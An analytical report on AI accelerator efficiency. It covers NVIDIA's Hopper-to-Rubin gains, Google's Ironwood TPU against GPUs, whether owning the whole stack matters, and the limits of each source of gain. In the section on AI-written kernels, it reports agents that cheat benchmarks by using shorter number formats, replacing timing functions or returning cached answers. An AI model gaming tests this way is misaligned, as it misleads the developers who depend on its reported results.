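| NVIDIA, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second | GB300 | up to 30× per megawatt | about 20× |

Which row to use depends on the question. A company that must serve a very large model at 160 tokens per second per user may really need 30 times less power with Rubin. A forecast of total computing capacity should use a row nearer the top, because operators can give older chips work that tolerates slower replies, where Rubin's advantage is much smaller.

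### From Hopper to Blackwell

The previous generation shows the same spread. NVIDIA's H200 has the same 80-billion-transistor die as the H100, so GB300 has 2.6 times as many transistors per GPU as either.

| H200 or Hopper to GB300 | Published gain |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 8× per GPU |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 15× per megawatt |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 20× per megawatt |
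| InferenceX, fixed length, DeepSeek-R1 | up to 40× per megawatt |
| AgentX, Kimi K3 | about 80× per megawatt |

NVIDIA's own posts report the four per-megawatt gains. In *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* (February 2026), Eassa had already claimed a gain of up to 50-fold per megawatt over Hopper.

Epoch AI's 8-fold gain is 3.1-fold per transistor, more than twice the per-transistor gain its index gives for the step to Rubin. Blackwell's racks brought more memory for caches as well as a new chip. An eight-GPU H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights leave about 41 gigabytes per GPU for caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, and the same weights leave about 276 gigabytes per GPU, 6.7 times as much. Rubin kept both the number of GPUs in the rack and the memory per GPU, so it cannot repeat this gain in cache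 memory.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, too much for one H200 server. Quilici and colleagues say that neither NVIDIA nor the maintainers of the serving program vLLM have focused on tuning Hopper for this model, which would need custom kernels. Part of the 80-fold gap therefore comes from missing software for Hopper. AA-AgentPerf has a milder version of this problem. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself and warns that it may have more room to improve. In that benchmark, GB300 served 57.5 agents per GPU and H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold gain, or 16-fold per transistor.

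Number formats account for some of the rest. In an earlier InferenceX comparison by SemiAnalysis, GB300 was up to 100 times as fast as the H100 when GB300 ran in four bits and the H100 in eight, and up to 65 times as fast when both ran in eight, so the shorter format contributed a factor of about 1.5. The H100 baseline already used separate prefill and decode, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction, so these techniques alone do not explain the remaining factor of 65.

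Quilici and colleagues found that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the larger GB200 and GB300 racks on MiniMax M3, a smaller model with 432 billion parameters. The software that routes requests had become a bottleneck, and the racks lacked well-tuned kernels for spreading the model over many GPUs.

Multiplying the index gains for both generations gives an 18-fold rise from H200 to Rubin, which has 4.2 times as many transistors. Multiplying NVIDIA's AgentX figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro (15 × 30) gives a 450-fold gain per megawatt that means little, because NVIDIA probably found each maximum at a different speed, near the limit of the older system in that comparison.

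### Growth of installed capacity

Epoch AI has also applied its index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the capacity of these chips to serve agents rose 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit throughput rose 2.6-fold. Because shipments and the mix of hardware are uncertain, the first figure has a 90% probability of lying between 4.2 and 5.1.

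Most of this growth comes from buying more chips, so it doesn't directly measure the gain per transistor. The 1.8-fold difference between the two rates comes from a shift towards chips that suit the workload better. By mid-2026 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak 8-bit throughput (Google's seventh-generation TPU supplied about 14% of the inference capacity). Blackwell chips therefore had 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit throughput as all other chips combined. Part of that advantage comes from four-bit arithmetic, which peak 8-bit throughput doesn't include.

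The estimate depends on the assumed workload and period. Epoch AI's May article, which modelled Kimi K2.6 with at most 128,000 tokens of input, estimated that inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, in line with its estimate for computing power. The index overstated GB300's throughput on Kimi K3 by a factor of two, so the growth rate also depends on the assumption that it overstated older chips' throughput by a similar factor.

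Epoch AI expects the growth of inference capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. If additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the stock's growth will fall towards the same rate. The switch from H200 to GB300 raised capacity per GPU 8-fold, but the switch to Rubin will raise it only 2.2-fold, so the number of chips sold will have to grow faster to sustain even 3.3-fold growth in additions.

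## Whether one company must own the whole stack

Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Google's seventh-generation TPU together supplied about 87% of the world's capacity to serve AI agents. Both companies design their own accelerators, links and compilers, but this vertical integration may not be enough to explain their lead. Several other companies with complete stacks of their own have done badly, and outsiders now write much of the software that gets the best results from NVIDIA's and Google's chips.

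Even NVIDIA does not own every layer. In an April 2026 interview with Huang, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that NVIDIA sends a design file to TSMC, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and has Taiwanese manufacturers assemble the racks. So the claim to test is the narrower one that the gains depend on one company controlling the layers from chip design to serving software.

### How ownership could help

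A company that designs its own chips can show a design to its programmers long before launch. Suppose outsiders' software starts at half of a new chip's attainable speed and climbs steadily to full speed over a year, and operators use the chip for two years. The chip then averages 87.5% of its attainable speed, so a company whose software reached full speed at launch would get 1.14 times as much work from it. Early access does not guarantee early software, though. NVIDIA published its faster four-bit attention kernel about two years after Blackwell introduced the format.

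A company that owns the whole stack can also change both sides of an interface at once. NVIDIA widened Rubin's matrix units because it knew how its software splits large models across GPUs, and it could adjust the kernels to match. An independent compiler company could only have asked for the change. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) attributes Google's low inference costs to this kind of joint design across the compute die, the links between chips and the compiler.

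A company that pays for both the chip and the software can easily justify a circuit that uses a little silicon but saves programmers a year of work. If separate companies make the chip and the software, the chip maker pays for the circuit and the software company gets the benefit. A single owner also avoids paying a supplier's profit margin at each layer.

Close cooperation can provide some of these advantages without common ownership. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the SemiAnalysis founder argues that fitting the model, kernels and silicon to one another turns a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. One of his main examples is DeepSeek, which shaped its models' experts to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips without owning any part of the chips' design. NVIDIA also places engineers with its largest AI customers. Huang put the resulting speedup at about twofold, according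 to the interview notes in *YouTube Research · April 19, 2026* (2026).

### Google's TPU in other companies' hands

Google used TPUs mainly for its own products for a decade, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the chips' performance depended on Google's own software. Ironwood, the seventh generation (TPUv7), is the first that Google sells for other companies' inference. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for it, using the InferenceX benchmark and the model Qwen 3.5 397B. SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300. The tests on both companies' hardware used 8-bit arithmetic, ran prefill and decode on the same chips, and used no speculative decoding.

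| Cost per million tokens | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| At a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Most of this advantage comes from price. At 20 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip, only 5% more than the B200, but 50% more tokens per dollar. An hour of Ironwood must therefore cost about 30% less than an hour of B200. Across most of the range of speeds, Ironwood had lower throughput than the NVIDIA chips, and its advantage came entirely from its lower price. Google's full system of 9,216 Ironwood chips has a peak of 42.5 exaflops at 8 bits, or 4.6 petaflops per chip, against about 5 for Blackwell. Even at Ironwood's best point, its output per unit of peak throughput was therefore at most 14% higher than the B200's.

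The same data allow a rough estimate of how much money owning the stack saves. Ironwood's lead over the B200 is 50% at an outside buyer's cost and 77% at Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour. An outside buyer therefore pays about $1.21 per chip-hour, 17% more than Google, for the same chip running the same software. All of these costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates.

The test conditions also suited Ironwood. The test used 8-bit arithmetic and short inputs, so the B300 gained little from its extra memory and faster 4-bit units. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA's chips still led when they ran in four bits, with some loss of accuracy. At the point where Ironwood did best, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At moderate response times, GB300 racks with separate prefill and decode were about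 30% better per dollar than Ironwood, even with Ironwood priced at Google's internal cost.

Google had split prefill and decode for its own Gemini models for years, but started on a version for outside customers only a couple of months before the test. Outsiders had also lacked a good way to run PyTorch, the framework most of them use, on TPUs. Google's earlier software translated PyTorch programs into JAX, Google's own framework, and this extra layer caused many problems. Its replacement, TorchTPU, lets developers use the TPU directly from PyTorch, while Google's XLA compiler still produces the machine code. In *TorchTPU*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) aim for users to have to change only the line of code that names the device.

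Designing the chip and compiler together had also left a good deal of speed unused. Ibarra and colleagues describe an attention kernel that, for some models, filled half of every tile with padding. Rearranging the key-value cache doubled the space available for it, which raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 requests running and cut the median wait for the first token by 95%. On a small model, changing the block size another kernel used to process the cache made decode 49% faster. Google engineers worked on the TPU software with Inferact, a start-up founded by the creators of vLLM.

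Google opened TorchTPU's code in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model with it reached up to 52% of the chips' peak throughput. The company Zenteiq raised its daily output on an older TPU generation about fourfold with llm-d, an open-source program from Google, Red Hat and IBM that sends each request to a server already holding its context. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta serves models on TPUs with a PyTorch version of SGLang, an open serving program. SemiAnalysis had reported that Meta's researchers used TPUs through an older PyTorch bridge from 2020 to 2023, and that Meta then cancelled the contracts. Meta's return fits the view that software had held TPUs back, though price and chip supply could also explain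 it.

In November SemiAnalysis followed up with results on its AgentX benchmark. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, compare tokens per dollar for outside customers on four models:

| Model | Format on Ironwood | Ironwood's result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2–2.7× the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X, but behind NVIDIA in 4-bit |
| Qwen 3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of the GB300 in 8-bit, level with it in 4-bit |
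| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15–2.5× the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, competitive with the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive, although Meta designed the model for GPUs |

Inferact submitted the Kimi K3 result, and RadixArk, founded by SGLang's creators, submitted the Muse Spark Open result. Both companies helped build the TPU software, so they are not neutral, but neither belongs to Google. Outside programmers with open tools can evidently reach competitive speeds on a chip whose owner also makes its compiler. Inferact separately reported more than 700 tokens per second for a single Kimi K3 user on 16 Ironwood chips, 1.5 times the published vLLM result on 16 GB200 GPUs.

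NVIDIA responded to the first Qwen result by having engineers and coding agents work nights and weekends. Over most of the range, Ironwood still produced 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's first new GB300 entry, which used 4-bit arithmetic. Shan and colleagues think NVIDIA could regain a slight lead in 4-bit arithmetic, but not in 8-bit arithmetic on some models. The ranking of two well-designed chips can therefore change within weeks, depending on which company's programmers tuned the model most recently.

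### Open software on NVIDIA and AMD chips

NVIDIA controls its chips, firmware and drivers, but much of the software above them is open source. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf inference, NVIDIA ran the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL on vLLM, a program that began outside the company. Its DeepSeek-R1 entries used TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, which NVIDIA wrote and released as open source. The record DeepSeek-R1 gain on Blackwell Ultra came from Nebius, a customer.

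Red Hat, a software company, tuned the speech-recognition model Whisper on NVIDIA's L40S. Larger batches raised throughput by 40%, removing waits between the CPU and GPU added 12.8%, and recording kernel sequences with CUDA Graphs added 6%. Together these changes make the model about 1.7 times as fast. None of them required Red Hat to control the chip, but the last relied on a feature NVIDIA had provided.

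NVIDIA's ownership of the stack can slow down outsiders who need a change in a layer it keeps closed. Shan and colleagues report that a driver feature for capturing PyTorch programs in CUDA Graphs spent three months in NVIDIA's legal review, and that AMD, Google and Amazon now respond faster to outside suggestions. The complaint is based on what customers and PyTorch maintainers told SemiAnalysis, so it shows how such delays arise but not how much speed is lost.

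AMD designs its own chips and develops ROCm, their software platform, largely in the open, so it is a better test of openness than of single-company ownership. In the April MLPerf round, AMD's MI355X produced 3.1 times the throughput of its predecessor on Llama 2 70B. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports AMD's claim that the chip came close to or beat the B200 and B300 on GPT-OSS-120B and a video model. Some of AMD's figures came from tuning after the official submission.

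AMD does worse against rack-scale systems. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.10 on the MI355X and $0.06 on a GB300 rack, when each user gets 91 tokens per second. In MLPerf training in November 2026, the largest GB300 entry had 10,240 GPUs and the largest Ironwood entry had 8,192 chips, while the largest entry with AMD's MI355X had only 128. Hardwareluxx attributes AMD's small scale to the lack of a rack-scale system, which AMD plans to supply with its next generation. Weaker kernels probably explain part of the cost gap, but AMD's case gives little reason to think open code itself is the problem.

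### Eight accelerators compared

If owning the whole stack were enough, start-ups that design a chip and compiler together should have excellent software. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Meta, tested this more directly than any vendor's benchmark. It compared NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X with Google's TPUv5e, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq.

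With few users and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, specialised chips were much faster than the H100. Cerebras, which builds a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, took 23% as long per token, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. With larger batches, Cerebras lost its advantage, and SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU offered better combinations of speed and energy.

Power draw differed most when the chips had little to do:

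| Platform | Idle power, share of maximum | Power during decode, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| Intel Gaudi | 30% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras | 80% | 100% |

Power drawn while idle raises the energy used per token. A machine that runs at full power for one hour and then idles for two hours at 80% of full power uses 2.6 times the energy of the working hour alone, compared with 1.4 times if it idles at 20%. Golden and colleagues calculate that Cerebras matches the energy per token of a 32-GPU H100 cluster only if it is busy at least 34% of the time.

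Software was the start-ups' weak point. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, and Groq and SambaNova supported a few hundred of them. Groq's physical machines could not run PyTorch's standard attention operation, and its compiler could take over 4,500 seconds to build a model. Getting a Llama model to work on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand ran. Groq owned every layer from the chip's instructions to the compiler, which made its machines fast on programs its engineers prepared but very hard for anyone else to use.

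Golden and colleagues also measured how much software contributes. Switching off optimisations such as vLLM's settings and a fast attention kernel on the H100 raised the time per token by up to 2.14 times. Thirteen versions of Groq's software over six months made no significant difference to the model they tested. They conclude that hardware, above all memory bandwidth, explains most of the speed differences between platforms. Their machines are now old (the Gaudi was a first-generation chip and the H100 dates from 2022), and they had to measure SambaNova's power use on an earlier model. The results are therefore better evidence of how such companies' software matures than of which chip to buy in 2026.

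### Stretch and Itanium

Designing a processor and compiler together long predates AI. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, traces the practice to IBM's Stretch, a supercomputer of around 1960. IBM's hardware engineers, programmers and system architects worked together from the start, developing the instruction set, circuits and compiler in parallel. Stretch introduced techniques that later became common, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished.

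It was also a commercial failure. Yazdanbakhsh blames overambitious targets, high cost and production problems, and adds that developing everything at once made the project harder. When hardware, compiler and programs all change together, a delay in any of them holds up the rest, and engineers have no stable part to test the others against. For its next major line, System/360, IBM fixed a standard instruction set. Hardware teams could then change the hardware design beneath it, and programs written for one model ran on others.

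Intel's Itanium, launched in 2001, used EPIC, an approach Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard. An ordinary processor works out while running which instructions it can execute at the same time. EPIC simplified the circuitry by leaving that job to the compiler. If a chip can start six instructions in each cycle but the compiler finds only two that are safe to run together, the chip works at a third of its peak rate. Compilers of the time were not good enough, according to Yazdanbakhsh, and the new instruction set differed from that of Intel's existing x86 processors, which already had a large stock of software.

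AI workloads suit compiler-led designs better than ordinary programs do. Ordinary programs have many branches and memory reads whose timing the compiler cannot predict, whereas the size of a matrix multiplication is usually known before it runs. This is why Groq's compiler can schedule every clock cycle in advance. Mixture-of-experts models are somewhat less predictable because their routing varies from batch to batch. Itanium's other handicap has a close parallel in AI, where developers' existing code is mostly written in PyTorch. Google had to support PyTorch on TPUs before it could sell them widely.

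### When models change

A chip tailored to today's models may work poorly for the next ones. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) cites earlier work that found hardware investment pays off only if the intended use lasts more than about three years. Yazdanbakhsh notes that AI models change every few months.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) relates the benefit of a specialized circuit to the share of the work it was built to speed up. If that share takes 60% of the running time and becomes five times as fast, the whole job runs 1.9 times as fast. If a new kind of model reduces the share to 20%, the same circuit makes the job only 1.2 times as fast, and its silicon could have been used for something else.

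The matrix unit in a current TPU shows the risk. It is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, four times as many as in generations up to the fifth. The compiler pads any smaller matrix with zeros until it fills the grid. Llama 3 8B's attention heads are 128 numbers wide, so its attention multiplications can use at most half of the unit. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have heads 64 wide and can use at most a quarter. If attention would take 20% of the running time with the grid full, running it at a quarter of the speed makes the whole job take 1.6 times as long. Kernels can recover part of the loss by packing several heads together. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 work on smaller tiles and lose almost nothing at a width of 64.

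Ibarra and colleagues expect any chip maker to start by tuning the models that suit its hardware, because a model that fits poorly needs new kernels just to perform as well. The September results on Qwen 3.5 therefore probably make Ironwood look better than results on an average model would have.

The usual reply is that programmable chips limit the damage. According to the published notes of the April interview, Huang argued that AI developers rewrite their algorithms in every generation, and that only a programmable architecture can adapt to the changes. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* similarly concludes that TPUs succeeded by speeding up dense matrix arithmetic in general rather than one particular model.

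Qwen 3.5 provides some evidence for the reply. Many of its layers replace attention with Gated DeltaNet, a method that updates a fixed-size summary of the text with each token. Google's engineers wrote kernels for this method on a chip that has no special circuits for it. A later version that merged two steps into one kernel ran 1.4 times as fast in decode and 1.6 times as fast in prefill as the earlier kernels. The engineers spent hundreds of hours adapting to the new model, but they didn't need a new chip.

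Programmability has not stopped chip makers from specialising further. Google's eighth generation is the first with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). The inference chip adds 4-bit arithmetic, three times as much on-chip memory and a network that moves data in at most about 7 hops instead of 16. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA dropped the Rubin CPX, its specialised chip for prefill, after the Groq deal gave it a decode chip instead. Patel and Singh count Tesla's Dojo among the failures of specialisation. Tesla wound down this in-house training system in 2025, although it controlled both the hardware and the work that ran on it.

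Model developers also adapt their models to chips, which helps the most common chip stay common. Yazdanbakhsh discusses this as the "hardware lottery", in which research ideas succeed partly because they run well on existing machines. DeepSeek's design for Hopper, for example, uses attention vectors of 192 numbers, which fill only three-quarters of a TPU's grid. Google controls the TPU and its compiler, but that gave it no influence over DeepSeek's choice.

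## How long each source of gain can last

Each design improvement removes some kind of waste, and its gains end once that waste is gone. The overhead of issuing instructions cannot fall below zero, and a kernel cannot use more than 100% of peak throughput. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the point where such gains run out the accelerator wall. For AI accelerators, the remaining gains range from a few per cent for some sources to more than tenfold for others.

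### Instructions, number formats and sparsity

Larger instructions are closest to their limit. By Dally's figures, overhead takes about 16% of the energy of an 8-bit matrix instruction. Removing all of it would cut the total from 190 to 160 picojoules, a 1.19-fold gain. Dally attributes a 12.5-fold gain to complex instructions over the decade to 2022.

Number formats can probably halve in width once more, from 4 bits to 2. That could double peak throughput, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did, but with NVFP4's block scales it would cut storage only 1.8-fold, from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number.

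Even that step may make many models too inaccurate. Two bits can represent only four values, and four-bit training already needs higher precision in some layers. Rubin's 3-bit codes save memory but do not speed up the arithmetic. Operators who still run models in 8 or 16 bits have more to gain, because they can move to formats that current chips support.

Logarithmic numbers have a worst rounding error of 9% at four bits, against 13% for floating point, according to Dally's figures. Since each extra bit roughly halves the error, the difference is worth about half a bit. If designers could therefore use 3.5 bits instead of 4, and multiplier area grew with the square of the number's length, the gain would be about 1.3-fold. The circuits that add logarithmic numbers would offset some of that gain. Per-vector scaling would add less, because NVFP4's block scales already provide most of its benefit.

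2:4 sparsity can at most double the speed of the multiplications it covers. Rubin's rating of 50 petaflops already includes part of this gain. If every multiplication ran in sparse mode, the peak would be 70 petaflops, or 1.4 times the current rating.

### Larger racks and fixed power budgets

Each enlargement of a rack-scale system gives a one-time gain. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a roadmap that goes from 72 linked GPUs to 144 in one rack, and then to 576 across eight racks, though the 576-GPU system would be built only in low volumes for testing. Feynman systems would link 1,152.

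The number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model limits the gain from spreading them over more GPUs. The 1.8-fold gain came from each GPU reading fewer expert weights. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer, so each of 72 GPUs holds 3.6 on average, and each of 256 GPUs would hold one. Beyond that, a larger system reduces the weights each GPU reads only if software splits individual experts or developers build models with more experts.

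Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA has been unable to double the speed of its electrical links again, from 224 to 448 gigabits per second. Copper links also work only over short distances, so the largest systems need optical links between racks. An earlier NVIDIA concept for 576 GPUs used plug-in optical modules, which made it too expensive. The roadmap instead relies on optics built into the switch package.

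Chips have also become faster by drawing more power. The K20X drew 235 watts, and Rubin's original rating was 1.8 kilowatts, nearly eight times as much. A site with a fixed grid connection cannot benefit from this trend. If Rubin's rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, the site could power about a fifth fewer GPUs, and even if each ran 15% faster, total output would fall by 10%. Operators can free some of the power budget by tuning clocks and tightening power reservations, but they can make that gain only once.

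### Idle hardware and kernels written by AI

Utilisation has more room to improve. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed systems often run at only 5% to 20% of capacity, so full use would in principle give a 5- to 20-fold gain. Well-tuned training has less to gain (at most threefold for Megatron Core's DeepSeek-V3 run), and slow memory causes much of the shortfall in inference.

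Experts used to write fast kernels by hand, but AI agents now do a growing share of the work. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested how close agents could bring kernels to the limits of a Blackwell B200 GPU. It collected 235 problems from 124 AI models and used the roofline model to calculate the shortest possible running time for each.

On a scale where a kernel that matches the PyTorch reference scores 0.5 and one that reaches the limit scores 1, the agents' median score was 0.732. A kernel with that score removes about 63% of the time the reference takes beyond the limit. For example, if the limit is 1 millisecond and the reference takes 10, the kernel takes 4.3. Speedup over PyTorch was a poor guide to the remaining gap, because a kernel could run ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

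*SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool behind these limits, puts the average gap on the same benchmark at about 10-fold for fused kernels and 36-fold for low-precision ones. Real programs cannot close these gaps completely, because the calculation assumes that arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly and that launching a kernel takes no time. But Lin and colleagues allowed their agents only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so code written directly for the GPU should get closer to the limits.

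Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, let agents write such code in CUDA. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens to produce three kernels for DeepSeek models. People set up the workflow and redirected stalled searches, but they neither wrote nor edited the kernels. The comparison is with FlashInfer, an established library of inference kernels:

| Kernel | FlashInfer, relative to PyTorch | Agents, relative to PyTorch | Agents, relative to FlashInfer |
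|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts block | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |
| Sparse attention | 10× | 181× | 18× |
| Token selection for sparse attention | 52× | 1,101× | 21× |

The two sparse-attention kernels probably gained most because sparse attention was newer and engineers had spent less time on it. In an official contest, the agents' mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. Its two matrix multiplications already had core utilisation of 97% and 95% on long inputs, so Luo and colleagues expect further gains mainly from moving less data between steps.

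Results on production workloads are more modest. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 30 operations from Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, weighting each operation by its share of running time. The best agent reached 10.7% of the hardware limit. None beat the deployed kernels on the median operation, although Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1%. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data, and developers have released stronger models since the study.

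The results for two models imply that the deployed kernels also ran far below the limit, at very roughly 10% to 15% of it. GPT-5.5 reached 13% of the limit on the median operation and ran at 0.85 times the speed of the deployed kernels, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 10% at 0.99 times. Yang and colleagues then gave an agent reference kernels, expert notes and a way to restart stalled searches. In a small controlled study, this raised one model's score from 28% to 42% of the limit, and its kernels ran faster than the hand-tuned ones on both attention operations.

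In the contest too, agents with expert guidance wrote faster kernels than fully autonomous ones, according to *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an automated search at Meta produced speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

Agents also cheat, so developers have to check their speedups carefully. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of submissions, including some that computed in a shorter number format than the problem required and others that replaced the timing function. Luo and colleagues saw apparent gains of more than 1,000-fold from a kernel that stored its first answer and returned it in later runs.

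A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of a program. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that tests and improves its own programs, made an important matrix multiplication in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. In Alibaba's data, the main attention operation has a weight of 36%, so doubling its speed would make the whole workload 1.22 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the five heaviest operations, with a combined weight of 64%, would make it 1.47 times as fast.

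AI-written kernels therefore help chips reach their utilisation ceiling sooner but don't raise it. They could be most useful just after a chip launches, when its software is weakest.

### AI in chip design

AI also helps design the chips. Google adopted a circuit change proposed by AlphaEvolve for an upcoming TPU, and Google DeepMind (2026) says AlphaEvolve is helping to design the next generation. Google has also used AlphaChip, which arranges circuit blocks on a die, for three TPU generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reports power savings of up to 25% from its AI tool. A chip that did the same work with 25% less power would perform 1.33 times as many operations per joule.

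An experiment described in Tom's Hardware shows how quickly returns can shrink. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AlphaEvolve to search for better rules for deciding which data a processor's cache should discard. In two days, it found a rule that made Google's workloads run 5.3% faster than the previous best rule did. On an older set of tests that researchers had studied heavily, AlphaEvolve needed 18 days to gain 0.9%. The researchers said the work still needed a lot of human guidance.

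Engineers also still choose the architecture, while AI agents generally automate parts of the workflow, such as writing circuit descriptions, running design tools and correcting errors. However, Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that the start-up Architect Labs claimed in August 2026 to have designed a chip almost entirely with AI.

Faster design work could change the timing of gains more than their total. If designers can still raise performance per transistor tenfold and take ten years to do it, the average rise is 1.26-fold a year. If AI helps them do it in five years, the average rise is 1.58-fold a year, but the gains end five years earlier. AI could also raise the total by finding designs that people would have missed, though most published improvements are between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent.

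### Memory stacked on logic

At NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, Dally said that a four-bit multiply-add uses 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules) and that fetching its data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much energy, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. NVIDIA is therefore exploring ways to stack memory directly on the compute die.

The benefit depends on how often the chip uses each number it fetches:

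energy per multiply-add = 10 femtojoules + (10,000 femtojoules ÷ uses per fetch)

Suppose stacking made each fetch ten times cheaper. This is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measured figure.

| Uses per fetch | Energy now (femtojoules) | Energy with stacked memory (femtojoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 1,010 | 9.9× |
| 32 | 323 | 41 | 7.8× |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 | 1.8× |

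Decode with small batches would therefore gain most, and prefill would gain little. The key-value caches would benefit at any batch size.

NVIDIA has begun to plan for this. Patel and colleagues list custom HBM for Feynman, along with hybrid bonding, which joins dies face to face through very dense connections. They also expect the LP40, a future chip in the Groq line, to stack DRAM on its logic and come close to the speed of on-chip SRAM. Chen and colleagues expect wider use of 3D packaging within two to five years, but dense integration of memory and logic only in six to ten. A hot processor under a stack of memory is hard to cool and power, and a defect in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

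### The energy limit of silicon transistors

Physics sets a more distant limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy that a conventional silicon chip could use for one four-bit operation. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to that of charging the wires between them:

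energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

One estimate of the energy per operation assumes that each operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors and charges the same number of wires, each 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, switching the transistors and charging the wires each take about 0.05 femtojoules. Sampling the full ranges gives a typical total of 0.21 femtojoules, or 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

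Ho and colleagues calculated that conventional chips could become 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a plausible range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If GPU energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the rate they cite for 32-bit arithmetic, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. The estimate excludes several alternatives to conventional chips, including reversible logic, which recovers some of the energy it uses, and computing inside memory.

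Rubin is still about as far from the limit as the H100. At its dense 4-bit peak and 1.8 kilowatts, it performs 19 trillion operations per joule, about 1/240 of the estimated maximum. The H100's gap looks slightly smaller only because Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, but the ratio on current chips is lower.

Most of Rubin's energy goes to things other than arithmetic, including memory, links, leakage and moving data across the chip. At the same peak and power, Rubin uses about 100 femtojoules per multiply-add, compared with Dally's figure of 10 for the multiply-add itself. Dally's figure may be for a newer process than Rubin's, in which case arithmetic's share on Rubin would be more than a tenth. Even so, designers can save much more energy by moving data less than by improving the multipliers or the instructions.

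### Transistor counts into the 2030s

Ordinary shrinking will add little to transistor density. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres at the 3 nm node to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise only 1.6-fold.

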